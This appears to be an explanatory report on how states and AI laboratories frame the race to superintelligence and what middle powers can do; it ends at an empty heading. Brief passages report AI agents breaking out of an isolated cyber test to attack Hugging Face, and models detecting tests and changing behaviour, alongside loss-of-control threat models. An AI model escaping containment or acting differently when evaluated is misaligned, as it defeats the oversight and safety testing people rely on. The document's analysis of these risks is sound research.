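# Superintelligence as a national security issue: how states and AI laboratories frame the race, and what middle powers can do

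## The race, the countries in it and the countries outside it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far surpass humans in nearly every intellectual field. American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on systems that some of their leaders expect to become superintelligent, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Governments and companies increasingly describe this race as decisive for national security. They argue, roughly, that whoever builds superintelligence first, or stays far enough ahead, will hold military and economic power that no one else can match.

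Most countries are not racing to build superintelligence. They buy AI from the two that are, the United States and China, and a few of them sell those two the parts. Their governments must ask whether the security argument holds and what a country that cannot win the race should do. The second question matters even if the security argument fails, because a country that runs its hospitals, ports and power grid on foreign AI can lose access in a tariff dispute, whether or not superintelligence is ever built.

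### The vocabulary

How close superintelligence is depends largely on whether models keep improving at a predictable rate as developers add data and computing power. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if they do, as many AI company leaders believe, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. He adds that other researchers are more sceptical.

Since September 2026, "super intelligence" has also had a much weaker official meaning in Washington. President Trump announced on 22 September that he wanted to rename the technology (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). A week later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Under the order, whose wording appears in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new term covers exactly what an existing statute covers,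 which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. This includes a bank's credit-scoring program. The official meaning may change again, because the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was given 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). Readers of American documents therefore have to check the date, since "super intelligence" probably refers to a hypothetical machine in a document from August 2026 but may refer to chatbots in one from November.

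A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, a status it sometimes loses within weeks. People in the field call the companies that develop these models laboratories; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This race differs from earlier ones because the laboratories are private businesses, whereas public money drove American work on nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with more than $109 billion of private investment in AI in 2024.

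Laboratories usually keep their best models to themselves and let customers use them over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that determine how the model responds), and from then on anyone with the hardware can run it without the developer's consent. Chinese companies publish open-weight models not far below the frontier, and other countries can obtain them at very low marginal cost, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out.

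Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, so it can overstate the performance of a chip with slow memory.

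An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to supply a technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. The United States has used export controls for years to keep advanced chips from China, and it keeps extending them. A rule of 16 November 2026, explained in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies more compute than roughly 760 H100s provide. This extends the controls to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, if it rents that much compute to Chinese companies.

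### Who leads, and by how much

Money is the easiest thing to count and probably the most misleading. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). But Brookings notes that the Chinese figure excludes much of the money that the state directs. Stanford HAI itself lists a $138 billion state fund that China announced in the same year. The fund can't simply be added to the $12.4 billion, because it is an announced total and not a year's spending, but it is reason enough to distrust the ratio.

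Capital spending gives a fairer comparison, since much of it goes into data centres and the chips that fill them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft told investors in October and gets $720–740 billion for 2026. Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gives the same two figures. The best figure we have for China is a Goldman Sachs projection, reported second-hand by Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*, of about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. This is against $764 billion for the four American firms plus Oracle, a ratio of about seven and a half to one. Brookings concludes that no coalition of other countries can come close to matching American spending dollar for dollar.

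Shares of world compute depend on what is counted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, offers three counts. *AI supercomputers performance share by country* covers clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) by location. *Geopolitics of AI* includes a newer estimate, based on customs records, of which countries chips have ended up in. *Hyperscalers control most compute* counts compute by owner, regardless of location. The last column below is calculated by subtraction.

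| What the count covers | United States | China | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of GPU clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| AI compute since 2022 by where it ended up, October 2026 | 72% | about 10%, including chips China makes itself | about 18% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone | part of the remainder | 29%, including China and all other American owners |

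The first two rows use different methods, so they don't show that China's share fell from 15% to 10%. In both, the rest of the world divides a small remainder. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, have marginal shares in the 2025 count, and MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that draws on Epoch's data, puts the whole European Union below 5%. Counting by location also overstates these countries' position, since American firms quite often own the data centres there.

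China relies on chips it does not fully control. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because of a shortage of a specialised kind of memory. ChinaTalk estimates that about a fifth of China's compute is in rented data centres abroad, which the November rule targets. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so people outside China know the size of its stock only roughly.

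The best American and Chinese models perform similarly despite the large gap in compute, at least on the most popular measure. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the difference at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the leading American model had 1,503 points there and the leading Chinese model 1,464, according to Heffernan. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two Arena scores is meaningful, so a percentage of the score is not very informative. A difference of 39 points implies that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons.

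That is close to parity in pleasing users, but defence ministries worry about other abilities. Heffernan reports that American and British evaluators jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, and found its cyber capabilities well below those of the newest American models. The United States also leads in the number of notable models. South Korea's science ministry, cited by Brookings, credits the United States with 59 in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight.

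Perhaps the most useful single figure is the American lead in months, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts at about six and a half. As Heffernan summarises the institute's reasoning, America has about 16 times as much training compute, which alone would imply a lead of some 13 months. Chinese laboratories then recover about half of that through distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The estimate is model-based and relies on a disputed allegation, since China denies that its companies distil American models in the way Washington describes. The institute also urges tighter limits on Chinese access to foreign chips and cloud services, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a report by the Russian trade site ServerNews. Still, the estimate fits the other evidence better than either "23 to one" or "2.7%" does.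 A follower can copy much of what a leader has learned for far less than the leader paid, but not the data centres it needs to offer even a copied model to many users at once.

### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model starts with a chip design, usually from Nvidia, which has over 80% of the market for AI chips, according to MUFG. To make the chip, a factory needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, along with optics, measuring instruments and very pure materials. Much of this comes from Europe and Japan, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The factory most likely belongs to TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a South Korean speciality that Epoch AI's *AI Chip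 Components* lists as the third critical component. Tens or hundreds of thousands of finished chips then go into a data centre, which needs about as much power as a town. There the laboratory trains the model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through the chips and adjusting the model's parameters until its outputs become useful. OpenAI and Anthropic own little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, as Epoch AI explains. Customers use the trained model by sending requests over the internet to a data centre that holds it. Because the model stays there, whoever runs it can cut a customer off at any moment, as users of two Anthropic models found after an American government order in June 2026.

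A government outside the race can act at any of these stages, though others can constrain it at each one. It can buy chips and build data centres, but this makes it dependent on Nvidia and on American licences. It can sign contracts for access to models, or keep a published model on its own machines in case that access stops. If one of its companies makes a part that others need, it can threaten to withhold that part. It can also set conditions on what foreign companies sell to its citizens.

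### Who counts as a middle power

Countries with enough weight to try any of this are usually called "middle powers". Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the term popular again in January 2026, when he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that such countries had to act together or end up "on the menu".

There is no agreed list of middle powers. *How to survive a predatory world order*, in the Hindustan Times, defines a middle power as any country with some means of influencing world events, whether size, wealth, industry, diplomacy or armed force. Perhaps ten or fifteen members of the G20 group of large economies qualify easily, among them Australia, Canada, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and Turkey. Other countries are harder to classify because the criteria point to different answers. Russia has nuclear weapons and a place among the leading powers, but its economy is weak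 and depends on China. Some people in India and Brazil see their countries as rising great powers and would dislike the label. The Netherlands and Taiwan are small, but the chip industry cannot replace their leading firms. Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have interests that extend far beyond their size. Agreement is even less likely because the label also implies a claim to status.

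Writers on AI define middle powers to suit their subject. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as "middle AI powers", while Brookings focuses its proposals on Europe, Japan and South Korea because of what their factories make. For questions about the race, it is enough to define a middle power as a country with real economic or diplomatic weight that does not lead in frontier AI. In practice, that means any country with such weight other than the United States and China. The EU belongs in the discussion as a bloc because it makes rules and spends money as one, though slowly.

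The countries outside the race have different interests. South Korea sells memory that American chips need, while Brazil has nothing comparable in that trade. To recruit these countries, the United States set up Pax Silica, a group it leads on supply chains, and China initiated the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan has signed up to both. The governments also disagree about whom they need protection from. According to Hindustan Times, Brazil, India and South Africa question Canada's right to lead, while the view in Tokyo is that only America can deter China, so a coalition that annoyed Washington could hurt Japan more than dependence on American AI does.

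## Testing the argument that superintelligence is a national security matter

Most versions of the security argument go through the same four steps:

1. Superintelligence may come soon, perhaps within a few years.
2. It would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that the owner could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.
3. A hostile state could get it first.
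4. Therefore the government must secure, steer or speed up its development.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he calls superintelligence the most powerful weapon mankind will ever have developed and concludes that "the United States must win". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts much of his reasoning but argues that rival states should deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance. RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the American government, is more cautious. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND's Jim Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model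 equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans.

Much of this writing is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Many of these writers expect superintelligence to follow soon after, because AGI could do AI research.

### Three dangers under one word

People who call AI a security matter may mean any of three dangers. The first is misuse, where terrorists or criminals use AI to make a pathogen or attack a power grid. The second is dominance by a rival state. The third is loss of control, where AI systems pursue goals that nobody wants and people can no longer stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the threats in the same way.

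Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd count five "hard problems" instead, which James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, lists in his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Two concern dominance: sudden "wonder weapons" and a shift in the global balance of power. Another, non-experts gaining weapons of mass destruction, is a form of misuse, and a fourth, artificial entities that threaten the world by acting on their own, is loss of control. The fifth, strategic instability, comes largely from the competition itself, since states that hurry to get AGI first may misjudge one another.

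To prevent misuse, a government would restrict access by guarding trained weights, tracking chips and screening customers. Which superpower leads matters little for this purpose, and Fearon thinks the United States and China could share an interest in keeping dangerous AI abilities from terrorists. A government that fears a rival's dominance has reason to speed up its own development or slow the rival's. If it fears losing control of AI, it has reason to want all laboratories to slow down, including its own country's, because a system that has escaped its American developers is no safer than one that has escaped Chinese developers.

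These policies conflict with each other. A faster race lets thieves steal more dangerous models sooner, and gives developers less time to check that they can control what they build. Slowing down at home gives the rival time to catch up. Restricting access does not slow the race between those who keep it, and it most hurts countries that buy their AI abroad. Mitre himself has said that progress against one of the five problems could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave. So a minister who accepts that AI could help terrorists make a pathogen has a reason to screen customers, but that risk alone is not a reason to race China.

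### How soon

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, predicts in the RAND collection that by 2027 AI will be capable of most economically valuable work done on a computer. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that survey and add that estimates of the time to AGI have fallen quickly. Many people now expect AGI within a decade. A few maintain that it already exists, so some of the disagreement must be about what counts as AGI.

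Measurements are more useful than forecasts here, though they cover less. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Time horizons are also growing faster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) used a doubling time of seven months, whereas METR's January table shows 89 days for the period since 2024. A correction in March then cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

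Most of METR's tasks are software tasks, and a 50% success rate would be too low for many jobs. It is also a guess that progress on long tasks will lead to superintelligence. That depends on AI systems taking over AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of this. Segal expects that further progress will need different types of models and new breakthroughs, and that unexpected bottlenecks could slow it.

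Hendrycks and colleagues warn against trusting sceptics by citing Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. One mistaken sceptic doesn't prove much, but a government doesn't need proof to make plans. The measurements of 2026 make an early arrival of superintelligence likely enough to plan for, although they don't support a specific date.

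### Whether a lead would be decisive

Amadori and colleagues describe how a small lead could turn into domination. At some point AI systems can do most AI research, so the supply of good human researchers no longer limits progress. The country with the best AI then improves its AI fastest, and its lead grows. It uses its systems to work on weapons, sensors and factories, and can eventually disarm its opponents cheaply. This scenario depends on developers keeping control of their systems throughout. Experts who also expect fast progress but don't assume developers will keep control predict human extinction or permanent disempowerment instead.

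Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed over 3,000 of its tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. The arithmetic roughly holds, since at ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of progress. But at that rate, the estimated American lead of six and a half months equals little more than five years. Aschenbrenner argues that even a lead of months could be decisive during an "intelligence explosion", when it might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

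Much then depends on whether the leader pulls away before others copy its work. Distillation already seems to halve the American lead. Aschenbrenner himself expected worse, warning that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months (quoted in Axios, 2024, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*). The narrowing gap in users' votes also counts against the idea of a lead that widens by itself. Believers can fairly reply that the widening starts only once AI research is largely automated.

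Hardware takes longer to copy than software, but it also takes longer to build. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, suppliers and soldiers who know how to use it. Fearon points out that this involves thousands of small decisions, and that the people and organisations making them disagree and have information that no central planner has. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to the countries that use AI to make their defence industries more efficient, which depends on good government at least as much as on good AI. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories and economies to grow by tens of per cent a year. That may happen eventually, but it would probably take years, and rivals could use that time too.

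### Nuclear deterrence and cyber attack

A state with far better conventional weapons might still be unable to dictate to a nuclear-armed rival. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it could also escape nuclear retaliation and decide its rivals' fate. AI might make a strategic monopoly possible by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by improving missile defence enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Aschenbrenner adds that mouse-sized drones could sabotage the missiles in place and that hacking could shut down an opponent's forces.

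Fearon doubts that any of this would work reliably. A disarming strike consists of thousands of uncertain steps that must all succeed together, and no one can rehearse it. He does not see how even a superintelligent system could estimate the chances of success. The defender can add decoys, keep bombers in the air, or put submarines in Lake Baikal, where no foreign navy could hunt them. It could even smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance, where missile defence could not stop them. A cyber attack on command systems would have only a temporary effect unless physical attacks followed, and states can disconnect those systems from outside networks more rigorously than they do now. He points to North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy but is quite safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons, and an AI-driven boom in a rival's economy would not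 change that.

One weakness in Fearon's case is that countermeasures take years to build, and he concedes for conventional forces that the defender's speed could matter. He also admits that he doesn't know whether one side could find all the security holes in its own networks while disabling the other's, which could greatly help a conventional attack for a while. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can conceive of it, when something hard to conceive of may still be likely. But Fearon has a good answer. If superintelligence could do everything that physics allows, no defence would be safe, but racing to get it would make little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

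Leaders may still believe in a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, so a government could attack a rival's AI programme because it feared a first strike that was never feasible.

Fearon's argument offers most middle powers only limited reassurance, because it applies to states that have nuclear weapons. Against opponents without them, he expects early users of AI on the battlefield to make gains, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. Japan, South Korea and Canada have no nuclear weapons and rely on an American security guarantee, so a hostile power's dominance below the nuclear level would still be a serious threat to them.

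### The "normal technology" objection

Some critics doubt that AI will transform warfare or anything else so abruptly. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity, which changed a great deal but took decades, because people and organisations had to rearrange their work around it. This view resembles what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over some or most human tasks, but they do not expect it to give one country weapons that defeat all the others, or to wipe out humanity. If they are right, AI still matters to defence ministries, as radar and the internet did, but a country that gets it a year late would face only an ordinary disadvantage.

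Models improved faster in 2026 than most people expected, but this only partly answers the objection, which is mainly about how quickly people put inventions to use. Hospitals and armies do not reorganise just because a model can do 16-hour tasks.

Hacking doesn't require anyone to adopt new technology, because an attack can run on computers and networks that already exist. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during what should have been an isolated test of their cyber abilities. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The "normal technology" view therefore looks weakest on cyber attacks and strongest on the new missiles, sensors and robot factories that a strategic monopoly would require.

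### Whether China is racing

The claim that a hostile state could get superintelligence first can mean that China is able to win the race or that it is trying to. Aschenbrenner's case in *Situational Awareness* is mostly about ability. He argues that China could make good AI chips with older manufacturing methods and might do so at large scale within a few years. He also argues that China could outbuild the United States, having added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as America has in total, and that it could steal the algorithms or the finished model.

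So far the prediction about chips looks poor. Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does, and spare electricity is of little use without chips. Copying looks like a more promising way for China to catch up, but it would still leave China slightly behind. To get ahead, China would then have to move faster than the United States, which Aschenbrenner thinks it might do by taking fewer precautions. It is therefore easier to believe that China could reach superintelligence shortly after the United States than before it, though even that prospect would be enough to frighten Washington out of slowing down.

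The evidence about states' intentions is limited. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to win such a race, at least in public. They also see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies aimed at beating China. Washington has not consistently acted as though it believed in the race either, since it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. However, the November 2026 rule on data centres abroad suggests that it does believe in the race.

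There is some evidence for a race. Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's primary objective, and Segal describes a decade-old Chinese programme for moving technologies such as AI from civilian firms into the armed forces. But Alibaba is a company, and the military programme covers far more than superintelligence, so neither amounts to a state project to build it. A secret project would leave little public trace, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is a better guide to where the story of a race came from than to what Beijing will do.

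His criticism is also narrower than its title suggests. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he disputes that China is already acting on that prospect. If American officials act as though it were, China could feel forced to race, and the claim may become true.

### What carries over from nuclear weapons

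All these texts compare AI to the atomic bomb, and the comparison gives the security argument much of its force. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison to draw lessons for AI. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause global harm. Both also depend on a scarce physical input, so several authors propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control uranium. However, chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation.

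Some of the differences affect the argument directly. States ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas companies build frontier AI and understand it better than the officials who would have to regulate it. Each bomb needs new fissile material, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. Hatz finds that the spread of released weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

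Superintelligence may also arrive without a visible demonstration. In August 1945 the whole world learned at once what an atomic bomb could do, yet the great powers still failed to agree on controlling it. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the threshold for AGI as unknown and "potentially unknowable". A government might not realise that a rival had crossed it, or might panic over a rival that had not. Warnings from laboratories would not resolve this uncertainty, since outsiders could not easily check them.

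The history behind the nuclear analogy is also disputed. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a healthy lead in AI and then use it to impose safety rules on everyone else, as he says it did with nuclear weapons. Hatz reports a different reading by Boudreaux and colleagues. In 1946, when the United States had a nuclear monopoly, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. On this account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If that is right, a large American lead in AI might make an agreement with China harder to get.

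### From the premises to a policy

Even if superintelligence is near and would be decisive, and China could get it, the conclusion that governments must "secure, steer or speed up" development combines policies that each need separate support.

Securing the weights has the broadest support because it guards against all three dangers. Theft could arm a terrorist, help a rival or put a dangerous system in the hands of someone careless. Secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder and damages the trust that cooperation needs. Steering is harder to judge in the abstract because it could mean anything from mandatory safety tests to a government takeover of the laboratories.

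The case for speeding up requires the most additional assumptions. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach points out that the plan for a government takeover depends on three conditions holding together, namely rapid progress, decisive military stakes and AI that stays controllable. If each were 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all three would be about 34%. They are probably not independent, which is a problem for the plan because faster progress makes a decisive advantage more likely but leaves less time to learn how to control the systems that would provide it.

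Aschenbrenner takes loss of control seriously. He argues that a leader with a two-year lead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe, whereas a leader with a two-month lead could not. This is the best argument that speed and safety go together, and it has force if a close race is coming anyway. But it works only if the leader uses its lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. They add that China might attack before the lead became decisive, and that an American monopoly could tempt a would-be dictator at home. Others go further and call the race a "Manhattan trap", in which the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race.

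The evidence on loss of control is uncertain but not negligible. Forty per cent of the researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. According to Rendall and colleagues, current models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response, which makes safety tests harder to trust. Fearon, who does much to weaken the case for a decisive advantage, says he has no considered view on AI systems with their own agency. His argument is therefore a good reason for a government to resist a crash programme, but not to worry less about losing control or about misuse, which he thinks deserves more attention than it gets.

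## Deciding whether to race, deter or hold back

A government can accept every step of the security argument and still do better by not racing. The value of racing depends on what the rival does and on the chance that the race ends in disaster for everyone. A simple game-theoretic model shows how these two factors interact.

### A game with invented numbers

Two equally strong states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100, losing 20 and joint restraint 70, while a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, is worth 0 to both. These numbers are illustrative.

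If both states race, each wins half the time, so a race that avoids disaster is worth 60 to each on average. With a probability *r* of disaster, each expects 60(1−*r*). A state that races alone wins nine times in ten, so if there is no disaster, the race is worth 92 to it and 28 to the other state on average. The probability of disaster is now *q*, presumably lower than *r* because nobody is close behind. The lone racer therefore expects 92(1−*q*), and the state that held back expects 28(1−*q*).

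| What happens | Value to a state at low risk (*q* = 10%, *r* = 20%) | Value to a state at high risk (*q* = 30%, *r* = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| It races alone | 82.8 | 64.4 |
| Both race | 48 | 36 |
| Only its rival races | 25.2 | 19.6 |

At low risk, each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (82.8 against 70) or races (48 against 25.2). Both therefore race and get 48, although both would have preferred the 70 from joint restraint, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At high risk, a state does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (70 against 64.4), but to race if it expects its rival to race (36 against 19.6). Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, so the states have a coordination problem, which some authors call a trust dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem when *q* rises above about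 24%, the point where 92(1−*q*) equals 70.

That switch depends on whether a state would still want to race if its rival stopped, so the risk of a two-sided race, *r*, does not affect it. But *r* does matter to a state whose rival is already racing. With *q* at 30%, such a state does better by holding back once *r* passes about 67%.

The switch point depends mostly on two of the invented values, those for joint restraint and disaster. It falls to 13% if a government thinks joint restraint is worth 80, and rises to 35% if it thinks 60. If a disaster is worth −100 because it could mean extinction, the switch point falls to about 11%. The value of defeat matters surprisingly little. Setting it at 0, as bad as disaster, only moves the switch point from 24% to 22%.

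The game also assumes that governments choose once, control their companies and agree about the risk. If one government trusts its engineers and puts *q* at 5%, it will race, and its rival, knowing this, will race too. Even when both governments see a high risk, as in the right-hand column, holding back is the better choice for each only if its rival is at least 75% likely to do the same.

Middle powers are not players in this game, but their preferences may differ from those of their allies. Suppose an American victory is worth 60 to Canada, a Chinese victory 20 and joint restraint 70. A lone American race is worth only 56 to Canada even with no risk of disaster, so Canada prefers joint restraint at any level of risk. Canada would suffer the full harm of a disaster but get only part of the benefit of an American victory. Once both superpowers are racing, it still wants the American side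 to win.

### The case for getting there first

Most advocates of a race believe that China will race anyway, so they consider only the last two rows of the table. Some add a moral argument. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. People in middle powers may care about this even more than Americans do, since they would have to live with whoever wins.

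*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out the case for it fairly. AI that reliably did what its designers intended could cure diseases and raise living standards, and it would be better to have these benefits sooner. To learn how to control the most capable models, researchers may also need to study them and use them as research assistants. Slowing down could therefore delay safety work as well as the benefits.

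That last argument is serious, but racing also gives safety researchers less time. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Many of their tests are also of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping when a test goes badly. And controllable AI would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. People could still misuse an obedient system to seize power, or start a war to prevent a rival from getting one. Rapid change could overwhelm institutions one after another, and competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to machines.

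These risks alone do not show that racing is irrational. The two philosophers start from a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, a joint race 2 and being left behind 0. They lower the value of a joint race to 1 to account for the risks, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, because they leave the value of racing alone at 4. So their conclusion depends on two further claims, that the prize is smaller than it looks and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race. The laboratories' poor security gives some support to the first claim, since a leader that can't keep spies away from its model weights may not stay far ahead. The second is plausible, but it counts against racing only if the rival has not yet decided whether to race.

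### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should also expect the race to be very dangerous. It assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A nuclear-armed rival would then see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the Americans could finish.

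The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals had not noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no reason to race them. Hiding the project is unlikely to work at this scale. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but only if they were so close behind that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Better secrecy does not solve the problem either, because rivals can keep up by stealing the research while their spies have access, and have more reason to attack once they lose it.

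The advantage would also have to come suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. But sudden progress is the hardest to control. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people in the winning country the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. This should worry America's allies, who prefer an American victory mainly because the United States is a democracy.

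Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma and that they could cooperate even if verification were "far from perfect". Their own numbers give mixed support for this. In their payoff table, read as their text requires, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it is left behind. With those values, an 11% chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify restraint. But they also give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. They accept that a state concerned only with survival would go ahead. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. The example leaves out the risks of war and of tyranny at home, which would lower the 90% threshold by an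 unknown amount.

Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections. Arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not yet part of the wider economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because it would need the largest data centres, though they admit that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this. The bigger difficulty may be that laboratories are approaching superintelligence through general-purpose models that they also sell to banks and hospitals, so inspectors would have to separate superintelligence work from ordinary commercial work within the same company.

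### A moratorium out of self-interest

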